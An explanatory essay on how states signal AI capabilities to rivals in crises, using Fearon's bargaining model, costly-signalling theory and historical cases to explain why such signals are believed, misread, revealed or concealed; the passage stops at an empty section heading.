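# Signalling AI capabilities to a rival state in a crisis, and how such signals are misread

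## Why a rival's AI capability matters in a crisis

A state signals AI capability by giving another state evidence of what its AI can do, in the hope of changing the other state's behaviour. In a dispute, what each government will concede depends partly on what it expects to happen if talks fail, and AI now affects those expectations. A government may give ground if it believes its rival's AI could disable its power grid, but if it underrates that AI, it may reject terms it should have accepted. Political scientists study such signals as part of coercion and deterrence in international relations, but they developed most of the theory before these AI systems existed, to explain armies, fleets and missiles.

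### The basic terms

A *crisis* is a confrontation between states in which war has become much more likely than usual. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, 2024), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, distinguishes crises from the long-term competition that produces them. Rivals compete for decades through exercises, weapons programmes and alliances. In a crisis, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, they spend resources and run risks to gain an immediate advantage.

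In a crisis, a government needs to know three things about its rival: what it can do (*capability*), how much it will risk to get its way (*resolve*), and what it wants to do (*intentions*). Evidence about one is poor evidence about the others. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss how the United States might reassure adversaries who fear its future AI. An adversary may doubt that AI can deliver overwhelming power, or that the United States is on course to get it. Both are doubts about capability. Whether the United States would use that power to threaten the adversary's survival is a question about intentions, which an impressive demonstration of AI does not help answer.

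*Private information* is what one side knows about itself that the other side cannot directly see. For example, Carlos Perez, a security analyst quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, points out that China operates models it does not release, so the real gap between Chinese and American AI may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI distinguishes these models, which plan and reason across many fields, from narrow military applications such as image recognition, but says the boundary is blurring. Governments have not settled on a definition either. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that a presidential order of June 2, 2026 leaves the administration to define a "covered frontier model"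 and uses a classified benchmark of cyber capability to determine which models qualify. A foreign government therefore cannot check for itself which American models are covered.

### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

The standard account of how beliefs about capability lead to war comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon. Fearon's starting point is that war destroys things both sides value, so both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division of the spoils the war would produce. An explanation of war between rational states has to show what stopped them from agreeing.

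Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 100, which they can divide in any proportion. War would cost each of them 10, and A would win with probability 0.6. Fighting is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A, so A will accept any settlement that gives it at least 50. Fighting is worth 40 − 10 = 30 to B, so B will concede up to 70. Both therefore prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70 to war. In Fearon's notation, with *p* for A's chance of winning and *c* for each side's costs, this bargaining range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The range always exists if the issue is divisible, neither side enjoys gambling, and both agree on *p*.

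Suppose A now secretly acquires an AI system that raises its chance of winning to 0.85. A will no longer settle for less than 75. B still believes A's chance is 0.6 and offers at most 70, so no deal is possible. If B had known about the system, it would have conceded up to 95, and the two could have settled anywhere between 75 and 95.

B can also make the opposite error. If B believes 0.85 when the truth is 0.6, there will be no war, but B may hand over as much as 95 when the facts would have justified at most 70.

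| A's true chance of winning | What B believes it to be | Least A accepts | Most B concedes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 50 | 70 | Deal possible |
| 0.85 | 0.60 | 75 | 70 | No deal |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 75 | 95 | Deal possible |
| 0.60 | 0.85 | 50 | 95 | Deal possible, B may overpay |

The bargaining range is as wide as the two sides' combined costs of fighting, here 20, so B can underestimate A's chances by up to 20 percentage points before no deal is acceptable to both sides. An AI system that adds 10 points without B's knowledge still leaves room for a settlement. Lower costs of fighting would reduce this margin for error. If they were 5 for each side, the margin would be only 10 points.

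War can start even when B is rational and knows that A may have the AI system. Fearon also analyses a state that must make a take-it-or-leave-it demand without knowing exactly what kind of opponent it faces. Using the numbers above, suppose B is that state. If B offers 75, A accepts whether or not it has the system, and B keeps 25. If B offers 50, it keeps 50 if A has no such system, but if A does have it, A fights and B can expect only 5. The low offer is better for B on average as long as B puts the chance that A has the system below about 56 percent. A rational B will therefore sometimes run a large risk of war for a good chance of keeping more.

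### Why A cannot simply tell B

Fearon's central point is that A cannot solve this problem simply by announcing what it has, because B has no reason to believe the announcement. The last row of the table shows how much A stands to gain if B wrongly believes in the system, so an A without it would make the same announcement. Fearon proves a version of this for his model. If making an announcement has no downside, and the other side does not choose at random among demands, that side makes the same demand whatever it hears and the risk of war does not change. An announcement becomes informative only if making it has a downside that would deter a state that is bluffing.

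States also have reasons to hide strength. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders thought their forces would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. These estimates add up to well over 100 percent. Japan's was better informed because its intelligence service had a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in the region and its leaders knew what a decade of military reform had achieved. According to Fearon, most historians think the Japanese government would have compromised if the Russians had. But the Russians would not have believed an unsupported claim about the quality of the Japanese army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

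A state with a powerful AI system could find itself in much the same position. The analogy is imperfect because Russian observers could at least count Japanese ships. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and they expect rivals to disagree about how it affects the balance of power. Two sides could then go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

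### When the facts are known and war still follows

Fearon's other cause of war can operate even when neither side has secrets. Suppose both sides agree that A would win with probability 0.6 today, and both know that an AI system now in development will raise the figure to 0.85 next year. B would accept a split based on today's odds if it could be sure of keeping it. But next year A will be able to demand up to 95, and no court or police force can hold A to the old terms. B will therefore discount any promise of restraint from A, even a sincere one. If the expected drop in B's power is large enough relative to the costs of war, B may prefer to launch a preventive attack now. Fearon points out that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect to be invaded.

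How much signalling can achieve depends on whether the problem is one of information or commitment. Credible evidence that A's system works can save a deal if B underrates what A already has, but it may make matters worse if B is worried about what A will have next year. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online forum post that applies Fearon to superintelligence, claims that both problems contribute to a significant risk of war and that commitment contributes more. Patell and Guest are a little more hopeful. They concede that reassurance would probably fail if a rival were certain that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power and would abuse it. But real rivals will be uncertain on both counts, and lowering their estimate of the danger might be enough to keep them from attacking.

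Private information and anarchy do not make war inevitable. Fearon acknowledges that both are permanent features of international politics, and most disputes end without fighting. A later article, *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, so that the outbreak of any particular war is partly a matter of chance. Fearon's model explains how a hidden AI capability could wreck a settlement, but it gives no estimate of how often that would happen.

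### Three ways AI enters a crisis

The example so far treats the AI system only as a rise in A's odds from 0.6 to 0.85. Real systems could change the odds in quite different ways, and a rival would need to see different evidence to believe in each.

AI matters most immediately as a tool that a state can use during the crisis itself, above all in cyber operations. R&D World reports that Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic opened only to vetted partners in 2026, flagged more than 10,000 serious and previously unknown software flaws across roughly 50 organisations, and could write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) on its own. Those partners were defenders repairing their own products, and the number of flaws found is not a direct measure of the damage a state could do to a particular rival's networks in a particular week. Still, the capability already exists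 and works in secret. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were already compromised. In that case, *p* in the example would have changed before the bargaining began.

AI can also help a state's existing forces analyse intelligence, plan and choose targets faster. It has already influenced targeting in recent conflicts, according to the American intelligence community's threat assessment of March 2026, cited in The Cipher Brief. In January of that year, a Pentagon memorandum ordered the American military to become an "AI-first" force. *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026) criticises the memorandum for treating an AI arms race as a settled fact. The Cipher Brief argues that armed forces take years to absorb AI, so a lead of a few months between models means little on the battlefield.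 A rival that wants to estimate *p* therefore has to look at data, training and command systems as well as test scores.

A state may get part of its AI capability from its rival's companies. *Anthropic's 154-Page Warning Is the Best Argument Yet for Beating China*, an openly partisan newsletter article, summarises a report by Anthropic on users of its own models. According to the article, a user linked to Chinese military research wrote software for suppressing air defences, with a default scenario that listed targets on Taiwan, and an Iran-linked user assembled targeting recommendations against American naval forces.

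Finally, AI matters because states may expect it to shift the balance of power in the future. In the extreme case, it would give one state a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that the state could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Rendall and colleagues collect the fears behind this idea, including that AI could cancel an adversary's nuclear deterrent by locating its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building a leak-proof missile defence. All of this is conjecture, and Fearon himself argues in Perry World House's collection of expert papers, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that AI with human-level general abilities will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability. In the same volume, the political scientist Sarah Kreps sees the danger mainly in the long, ambiguous period before such AI arrives, when miscalculation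 is easiest. Both could be right, because a leader who wrongly expects to lose the nuclear deterrent has the same motive to act as one who rightly expects it.

A single model can matter in a crisis in all three ways at once. A government might show that its AI can find software flaws, intending a limited point about cyber operations, but its rival might take this as evidence about who will dominate the next decade.

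### Companies build, governments bargain

Fearon's model treats each state as a single actor that knows its own strength. That assumption is shaky for AI because private companies build the frontier models, and the governments managing a crisis may know their own side's capability only second-hand. The same holds in China, where *Red Lines* (2026), an American assessment of Chinese AI, counts at least seven developers of advanced systems.

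Richards and Arrington (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, write that states have come to view advanced AI as a strategic national asset rather than commercial software. In 2026 the US Commerce Department reportedly told Anthropic to cut off non-citizens from its two most advanced models, according to an opinion column, Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism*. Washington later lifted the controls on the more heavily safeguarded of the two. The column adds that Beijing has discussed export limits on its own companies' best models, and that the American order was excellent marketing for Anthropic. A foreign analyst may struggle to interpret such a restriction, because it might reflect a real danger, a political quarrel or a trade policy, and the company benefits if people believe the danger is real, whether or not it is.

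Rivals may not distinguish between a company and its state. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind. Those writers consistently treated the firm's capabilities as an extension of American state power, so AlphaGo served as a signal to them without anyone in Washington having to send one.

### What the evidence consists of

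A non-exhaustive search of news coverage up to October 2026 found no case of a state deliberately demonstrating a frontier model's capabilities to coerce a rival during a crisis. Such a demonstration could have happened in private, and the governments involved would have had reasons to keep it secret. Without a known public example to study, claims about how such signals work currently rest on formal models, experiments, and historical cases involving other weapons.

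Jensen and colleagues note that scholars have modelled signals of resolve far more thoroughly than signals of military power, which matter most here. They also warn that the historical record is uneven and prone to sampling bias, since most states conceal or exaggerate their strength.

Fearon identifies a problem for his own theory. If private information about capability often drove crises, leaders should sometimes conclude from a rival's refusal to back down that the rival is stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear instance of this in any international crisis, although leaders very commonly revise their view of a rival's resolve in this way. He suggests that disagreements about relative power may result less from secrets than from the difficulty of working out what new weapons and tactics will do. This possibility deserves particular weight for AI, because two governments could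 have the same test results for the same model and still disagree about what it would do in a war.

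## What makes a claim of capability believable

In Fearon's model, a rival learns something from a claim about capability only if making the claim has a drawback that would deter a bluffer. Whether the drawback is large enough depends on what the sender gains if the rival believes the claim, and on how large the drawback is for a state that has the capability and for one that lacks it. The reasoning comes from economics, where Michael Spence used it in the 1970s to explain how sellers convey the quality of what they sell. Political scientists have since applied it mainly to resolve, and some strong signals of resolve are poor evidence of capability.

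### When a signal separates

Suppose a government has an AI system that can break into well-defended networks. It would gain 10 if its rival believed this, because the rival would then give way in a dispute. A convincing demonstration costs 3. A government without such a system could fake the demonstration, perhaps by having hundreds of human hackers do the work in secret, but this would cost 12. The capable state gains 7 overall by staging the demonstration, while the incapable one would lose 2 by faking it. The rival can therefore infer that a state that stages the demonstration has the system. This outcome, in which only a state with the capability finds the signal worthwhile, is called *separation*.

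If faking instead costs only 6, an incapable state gains 4 from a fake that its rival believes, so both kinds of state send the signal and the rival learns nothing from it. The signal separates capable states from incapable ones when *c*<sub>real</sub> ≤ *b* < *c*<sub>fake</sub>, where *b* is the value to the sender of being believed.

A signal can meet this condition even if it costs the capable state little. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains that a credible signal has to be costly to a hypothetical dishonest sender, but not necessarily to an honest one. In the example, a demonstration that cost the capable state nothing would work as well as one that cost it 3. If it cost 11, no state would stage it, however hard it was to fake.

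A rival that knows a signal is easy to fake will not give way every time it sees it. A fake that costs 6 and may bring in 10 is worthwhile only if the rival gives way more than 60 percent of the time, whereas a genuine demonstration is worthwhile at anything above 30 percent. Some states without the capability may then bluff while others do not, so the signal still has some value as evidence. If half of all states have the system and demonstrate it, and a third of the rest fake it, the rival should estimate a 75 percent chance that a given demonstration is genuine.

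The rival also has to guess how hard a demonstration would be to fake. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), which is about AI developers who want to show good intentions, uses the word "fakeability" for how hard it is to send a signal without doing what the signal stands for. A rival that thinks faking takes half the resources it really does will dismiss a demonstration that ought to have convinced it.

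### Four ways of paying for a signal

Until recently, scholars of international relations worked with two kinds of costly signal, both from a 1997 article by Fearon. Quek (2020) argues in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that there are four, distinguished by when the sender incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does afterwards.

A leader *ties hands* by creating a penalty for backing down later. A president who publicly promises to defend an ally faces embarrassment at home and a worse reputation abroad only if they break the promise. Political scientists call these penalties audience costs.

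*Sunk costs* are payments the sender makes at once and cannot recover. Pure cases, in which the payments do nothing else, are rare. Mobilising troops is the standard example of a sunk cost, but it also improves the sender's odds of winning.

*Installment costs* fall due in the future, whatever happens. If the United States builds a nuclear base in another country to show that it would defend that country, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. Quek estimates the upkeep of one such base in Europe at about $260 million a year.

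*Reducible costs* are expenses that the sender incurs now but can partly recover by carrying out its threat. Bomb shelters are wasted money if peace holds, but they save lives if war comes, which makes war less damaging to the state that built them. Quek finds examples in the Cuban Missile Crisis. President Kennedy announced that he had evacuated the families of American personnel from the Guantanamo base. Later, Soviet military intelligence reported that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties, and the report reached the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev just before he wrote to propose a peaceful settlement. He had also just learned that American forces were on higher alert and that an invasion might be close, so it is unclear how much the hospital report influenced him.

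*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the four mechanisms to AI.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does the price depend on what it does later? | CSET's AI examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, public commitments to test models |
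| Sunk | Now | No | Licensing and registration rules for algorithms, large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems, tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, it can recover some of the cost | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret, work on AI investment standards, alternative design principles |

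The CSET report is about intentions, and none of these examples was chosen to show how powerful a government's AI is. A government that pays for testing facilities, for instance, gives some evidence that it means to use AI carefully. CSET also warns that companies may judge the sacrifice behind a signal differently from governments. A firm's commitment to test its models may delay a product launch, which matters a great deal to the firm but may look trivial to a foreign defence ministry.

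### Quek's experiments

In December 2017, Quek tested whether people respond to these costs as the theory predicts, using 1,707 American adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. All of them read that Country X and Country Z were disputing a piece of territory, and that X had threatened war if Z did not withdraw. Quek randomly assigned each person to one of the four kinds of cost, and set that cost at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". In the sunk-cost version, for instance, X had already paid the amount and could not recover it whether or not it carried out the threat, while in the reducible version X got the whole amount back if it carried out the threat. The respondents then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

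| Kind of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk costs made the threat more believable than no cost did (p < 0.001), and high tied-hands costs had a smaller positive effect (p = 0.035). The difference between installment costs of 0 and 10 was not statistically significant (p = 0.147), which Quek takes as a sign that people discount future payments. A low cost did not help in any of these three versions, and ratings fell slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount. This fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal weakness, because a determined state would have sent a bigger one. Only reducible costs raised credibility whether they were low or high.

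At cost 0, the four versions describe the same costless threat in different words, yet their average ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45. Raising the cost from 0 to 10 changed the average rating by less than this 1.34-point gap in every version except the reducible one. The wording evidently mattered a good deal, and some of the advantage of reducible costs may come from their unusually low starting point.

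The respondents were also members of the public reading about imaginary countries. Quek cites a study in which a sample of elites reacted to costly signals much as ordinary citizens did, but in Quek's own earlier games, receivers gave way just as often without a costly signal as with one. A more basic limitation for AI is that respondents judged whether X would fight, not whether it had the weapons it claimed, so the results are evidence only about resolve.

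### Why spending seldom proves capability

A state that announces huge spending on military AI shows that it has money and cares about the subject, but not that the resulting system works. If capable and incapable states must spend the same amount to be believed, and gain equally from being believed, a rival cannot tell them apart by their spending, because both will spend any amount below that gain and neither will spend more.

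If a capable state and a bluffer would have to spend the same amount on a signal, the spending can prove capability only if the capable state gains more from being believed. Suppose a state with a working system could keep a concession for years, while a bluffer would expect to give it back once the rival discovered the truth. Being believed might then be worth 10 to the capable state and 4 to the bluffer, so only the capable state would accept a sunk cost of 6. This argument depends on the rival eventually finding out, which is far from certain when the system is secret.

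In some cases, a dishonest state gains more from being believed than an honest one does. Patell and Guest examine whether sunk costs could show that a state on its way to overwhelming power would use it with restraint. They find that an aggressive state has more to gain from the rival's trust, so it will bear any sunk cost that a restrained state would.

Installment costs have the same weakness as sunk costs, and the rival must also trust the sender to keep paying. In CSET's example of tools that account for AI chips, a rival could learn from the readings how much computing power a state is using, but that evidence would be just as good if the tools were free.

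Tying hands can help make a claim of capability believable if someone will check the claim. A president who declares that the country's AI can blind a rival's radar risks his reputation only if the public will later learn whether this was true, and it may never learn if the crisis ends peacefully. A public commitment to let outsiders test the system is more informative, because a state without the capability would expect to fail the test.

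Reducible costs may be more promising than Quek's examples suggest. Suppose an air force dismisses most of its image analysts because an AI system now does their work. The savings will make up for the disruption if the system is as good as claimed, but otherwise the air force has damaged its own intelligence service. The dismissals therefore harm an incapable state more than a capable one, which is necessary for the signal to distinguish the two. But they show only that the government believes its system works. A government that relies on a company's assurances could dismiss its analysts in good faith and still have a system that fails in war.

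### Acts that only a capable state can perform

A state need not make a sacrifice to be believed if it does something that would be impossible without the capability. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations*, Jervis (1988, first published 1970) distinguishes signals from *indices*. A signal works because sender and receiver share an understanding of what it means, and a deceiver can send it as easily as an honest state. Jervis thought that even Kennedy's naval blockade of Cuba was a signal, because it could have been a bluff. An index is evidence that observers trust because they think the sender cannot easily manipulate it. A missile's 2,000-kilometre flight, for example, is an index that its range is at least that long.

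Slantchev, in *Military Threats*, illustrates the idea with a medieval siege in Syria. The Saracens had dug a mine under the keep of a castle defended by the Knights of Saint John. They invited the defenders to inspect the tunnel rather than simply announcing it, and the knights' own engineers reported that lighting the mine would bring down the keep. The garrison surrendered and left unharmed. The tunnel convinced the knights because nobody could have mimicked it, which in terms of the separation condition means that the cost of faking was infinite. Slantchev stresses that the tunnel's own cost had nothing to do with its persuasiveness.

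The example has several features that an AI demonstration may lack. The defenders could examine the tunnel themselves, they had experts who understood it, and what they saw was the threat itself. They also could not remove the threat after inspecting it. A state that revealed a flaw in its rival's power-grid software would meet some of these conditions. The rival's engineers could confirm that the flaw existed and that an attacker could exploit it. But they could then repair it, and they would not know whether an AI system had found it or a spy had bought it.

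An index proves only what the sender has done, and observers often infer much more. In Slantchev's other siege, in 327 BC, the defenders of a fortress on the Rock of Sogdiana told Alexander the Great that only soldiers with wings could capture it. Alexander offered a prize to anyone who could climb the cliff above them. About thirty men died in the attempt, but more than 200 reached the top and planted their flags. The defenders saw the men on the summit and surrendered because they wrongly assumed that the men were numerous and fully armed. A single successful cyber operation could likewise mislead a rival into believing that the attacker could repeat it anywhere at will.

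An index also works only if the observer accepts the link between the evidence and the capability. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), Yarhi-Milo's study of how leaders judge their adversaries, gives an example about intentions. Some officials believe that governments start wars to distract their citizens from trouble at home, so they will treat unrest in a rival state as an index of aggression, while colleagues who reject the theory will not. Officials could likewise disagree about whether an AI model's success on hard mathematical problems is evidence of military power, depending on whether they think general reasoning ability carries over to warfare.

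Evidence of capability can also change beliefs about intentions. Iran's test of a high-speed missile in April 2006 showed that the country could hit targets over a wide area. According to Slantchev, the test also added to Western fears that Iran meant to build nuclear weapons that could reach Europe.

### Threats that are riskier for the weak

A state that cannot show its capability directly may still reveal something about it by taking a risk. If a rival defies a strong state's threat, the strong state can fight with a good chance of winning. A weak state in the same position must either back down in public or fight a war it will probably lose. The threat is therefore more dangerous for the weak state, even if both use the same resources to make it.

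Slantchev's model of military moves includes the main factors that determine credibility. A state that has made a threat will carry it out if it prefers war to backing down, which requires *p* ≥ (*c* − *a*)/*v*, where *p* is its chance of winning, *c* the cost of war, *a* the audience cost of backing down and *v* the value of the prize. With a prize of 100, war costs of 40 and an audience cost of 10, the threat is credible if the state has at least a 30 percent chance of winning.

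Mobilisation can lift a state over this threshold. In the model, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' total forces. A state with 50 units against 150 has a 25 percent chance, so it would back down if its rival resisted. If it mobilises another 15, its share rises to 65 out of 215, or just over 30 percent, and it would fight instead. Slantchev concludes that token gestures do not work, because a show of force has to involve forces that could make a difference in battle.

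Slantchev assumes that both sides can see each other's forces and are unsure only how much the other values the prize, so the argument has to be extended to cover hidden capability. In the earlier dispute over a prize of 100, where war costs each side 10, suppose A would win with probability 0.85 if it has a secret AI system and 0.6 if it does not, and B thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it has one. If A makes no threat, they settle on 65 for A and 35 for B. A can instead demand 80 and commit itself so publicly that it would rather fight than back down.

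If B resists, war is worth 75 to A if A has the system and 50 if it doesn't. The settlement is worth 65, so if A has the system it should always make the demand, since even war is better for it than settling. Without the system, A gains 15 if B gives way and loses 15 if B resists, so bluffing is worthwhile only if B gives way more than half the time.

The two sides reach an equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing its behaviour, when B resists half of these demands and 37.5 percent of the states without the system bluff. A demand then raises B's estimate that A has the system from 20 to 40 percent. At that point B expects a payoff of 20 whether it fights or gives way, so it has no reason to resist more or less often. The threat conveys information about capability only because it risks war. In this example, a quarter of all disputes end in war, and in most of those wars A does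 not have the system.

The main attraction of this kind of threat is that A can make it without revealing how its AI works. But the threat is informative only if the AI would matter in the war that followed. If the system is useful only for writing better intelligence reports, states with and without it face nearly the same risk, so the rival learns little from the threat about whether A has the system.

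Conventional military moves also have the advantage of being visible to a rival. After the attack on its parliament in December 2001, India moved more than half a million troops to the border with Pakistan. The deployment cost about £1.1 billion, and 800 soldiers died in accidents. Giving an AI system control of cyber operations may also change a government's odds in a war, but it involves no troop movements that a rival can observe.

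### Pretending to be strong and pretending to be harmless

In the cases so far, the sender wants its rival to think it is strong. This is typical of coercion, in which a state tries to win concessions by threatening to fight. In reassurance, a state tries to persuade its rival that it is not a danger, so that the rival will not arm or attack. Yoder defines the two by which way a state has an incentive to lie. A state bargaining over a disputed asset gains by exaggerating how much it wants the asset and how hard it would fight, while a state trying to reassure its rival gains by hiding any aims that would alarm it.

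Yoder writes about goals, but the same reversal applies to capability. In coercion, a weak state has a reason to pretend to be strong, so its rival needs evidence that the state's AI can do at least what it claims. A successful demonstration can provide this. In reassurance, a dangerous state has a reason to pretend to be harmless, so the rival needs evidence that the AI can do no more than the state admits. Demonstrations are of little use here, because a state can hold back its best system or make it perform badly.

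Yoder argues that reassuring a rival is harder than threatening one, partly because honest reassurance does more harm to the state that sends it. A state that intends to fight can threaten publicly without expecting to suffer for it, but a peaceful state that cuts its forces to reassure one rival may leave itself exposed to another. If an honest state finds a strong signal too harmful to itself, it will send only a weak one that a dishonest state can copy.

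Shifts in power make cooperation less informative, because a state that is still weak has good reason to cooperate whatever it plans to do later. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s. It did little to upset the international order, but American observers knew that even a hostile China would have behaved the same way while it grew. Threats, however, become more believable, because a rising state that is willing to fight now will be more willing later. A state whose AI is improving quickly would be a rising state, so its rivals could reasonably take its threats seriously and discount its promises.

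The receiver may also be unable to tell why a state is cooperating. If a government accepts limits on autonomous weapons, it might have peaceful aims in general, or it might not care much about them. According to Yoder, states that use coercion have an incentive to be honest about which issues matter most to them, since they want concessions on those issues.

Yoder may exaggerate how much easier coercion is than reassurance. Much of the argument rests on audience costs, which supposedly let determined states prove, with little sacrifice, that they mean what they say. But Quek cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who studied a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs played a crucial role in any of them. Yoder does not claim that reassurance is impossible, and acknowledges that how often states use each kind of signal is an empirical question.

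In a crisis, a state usually has to threaten its rival and reassure it at the same time. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that a threat such as "stop or I'll shoot" contains a promise not to shoot if the other side stops. If the other side does not believe the promise, it has no reason to comply. An AI demonstration can prove exactly what the sender intended and still fail, because it does nothing to make that promise believable, which is Fearon's commitment problem.

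## Whether to reveal or conceal a capability

A state that could prove what its AI can do may still prefer to keep quiet, because the proof may help its rival defend itself or build the same thing. But if the state says nothing, the rival will bargain as if the system did not exist. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call weapons that depend on secrecy *clandestine capabilities*. Unlike a tank, such a weapon may stop working once the enemy knows about it. One of their examples is an alleged American effort to stop North Korean missiles before launch by cyber and electronic means. If North Korean engineers knew which flaws the Americans were exploiting, they could repair them.

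This dilemma can lead to war, as in the earlier dispute between A and B. The prize is worth 100, war would cost each side 10, and A's secret AI system raises its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.85. If A keeps the system secret and attacks, it can expect 75, whereas B, unaware of the system, would concede at most 70. If A reveals the system, B repairs some of its networks, which lowers A's chance of winning, and the two settle halfway between the least A will accept and the most B will concede. If the repairs lower A's chance to 0.80, A gets 80, which is better than attacking. If they lower it to 0.70, A gets only 70 and would do better by keeping the system secret and attacking. A therefore reveals the system only if the repairs would reduce its expected gain by less than the cost of war, which here means lowering its chance of winning by fewer than 10 percentage points.

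A cannot avoid the choice by announcing the system but withholding all evidence, because B would suspect a bluff. In 2016 Robert Work, then the American deputy secretary of defence, said of the Pentagon's approach, "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." That approach still requires deciding which capabilities to reveal.

### When disclosure is worth the loss

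Green and Long think the choice to reveal or conceal a capability depends on whether its owner could do the same job another way, and on how quickly and cheaply the rival could respond. One of their two examples from the early 1980s is CANOPY WING. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed this electronic warfare programme to interfere with Soviet command systems, including those that controlled nuclear forces. It would have been very valuable in a war, but the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, so Washington kept it secret.

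The Reagan administration chose to reveal a capability in 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007. It released intercepted Soviet air-defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. The method of interception was useful but hardly unique. The Soviets could have responded with new procedures and encryption, but these would have been expensive, and their air-defence forces were likely to resist a major overhaul.

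Many capabilities fall between these extremes. If a system is irreplaceable but the rival has no good response to it, the first condition favours concealing it and the second favours revealing it, so a government has to judge which matters more.

Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, examine the argument using the American hunt for Soviet ballistic-missile submarines. During the 1960s, the United States tracked these submarines very successfully and kept this secret, fearing that the Soviets would make them quieter. A spy ring then revealed the secret to Moscow, and the United States needed years to recover even part of the ability it lost. Holmes (2020), reviewing the article in *Article Review 145*, adds that the Soviets also changed where their submarines went. Early missiles had such short ranges that the submarines had to sail fairly close to American shores. Once the range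 improved, the submarines retreated to protected "bastions" near home, partly because Western tracking was improving too. A rival can thus respond to a capability by changing its behaviour, without inventing a technical countermeasure.

According to *Conceal or Reveal?*, the submarine case confirms the importance of both conditions, but it is a single case from a rivalry that lasted decades. Green and Long disagree with earlier scholars, including Fearon, who thought that states rarely gain by revealing secret weapons. They argue that a state can gain by doing so during a long peacetime competition, because it then has years to benefit from looking strong.

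A disclosure that is worthwhile in normal times might be a mistake in a crisis. Suppose that revealing a system would improve a state's terms in everyday disputes by 3 points but worsen its outcome in a war by 15 points. With a 10 percent chance of war, the expected loss is 1.5 points, so disclosure is worthwhile. If a crisis raises that chance to 50 percent, the expected loss is 7.5 points and the state should keep the system secret, unless revealing it would make war much less likely. The main disagreement about revealing weapons in a crisis is over whether it would have that effect.

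Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, an exchange between two critics and Green and Long, discuss another risk, that the technology will spread. A countermeasure only makes the rival harder to attack, but diffusion gives the rival or a third country the weapon itself. A state can therefore lose by disclosing even a system that nobody can defend against. This complicates the argument about uniqueness, because if the owner could easily replace a capability that relies on cheap and well-understood technology, rivals may also find it easy to copy. But they would probably have acquired such a technology soon anyway, in which case disclosure only helps them get it slightly earlier.

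### Showing what a weapon does but not how

A state may be able to reveal a weapon's effects while hiding how it works. Green and Long believe that the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. French intelligence had obtained the Farewell Dossier, which exposed most of the KGB's efforts to collect Western technology. American officials now knew what Soviet spies were looking for, which allegedly allowed them to feed the spies false information. The Soviets learned that stealth was real, but apparently not enough to defeat it, since the CIA still had no evidence in 1988 of a Soviet system that could. It is much less certain that this made the Soviets more cautious, and Green and Long say only that it may have strengthened deterrence.

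Holmes suggests a version that needs no lies, in which a navy could convince its rivals that it can hit ships precisely from a given distance while withholding the technical data on the missile, its sensors and its fire-control system. The difficulty is judging how much a rival's engineers could work out from what they see.

Even a state with little to hide may need to demonstrate its capabilities. Scholars have usually explained such demonstrations as bids for prestige or as ways to communicate interests and resolve. Montgomery (2019), in *Signals of strength*, argues that states also need them because military strength is hard to gauge, and a weapon whose power is in doubt may not deter a rival or reassure an ally. Holmes cites the strategist Edward Luttwak's comparison of Cold War warships. Soviet designers put missiles, guns and antennae in plain view on the upper decks, while American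 ships stored their missiles inside the hull. The American ships looked less impressive even though their technology was far superior. An AI model has no hardware that displays its skill, so a government that wants credit for that skill will probably have to show the model at work.

### What secrecy costs

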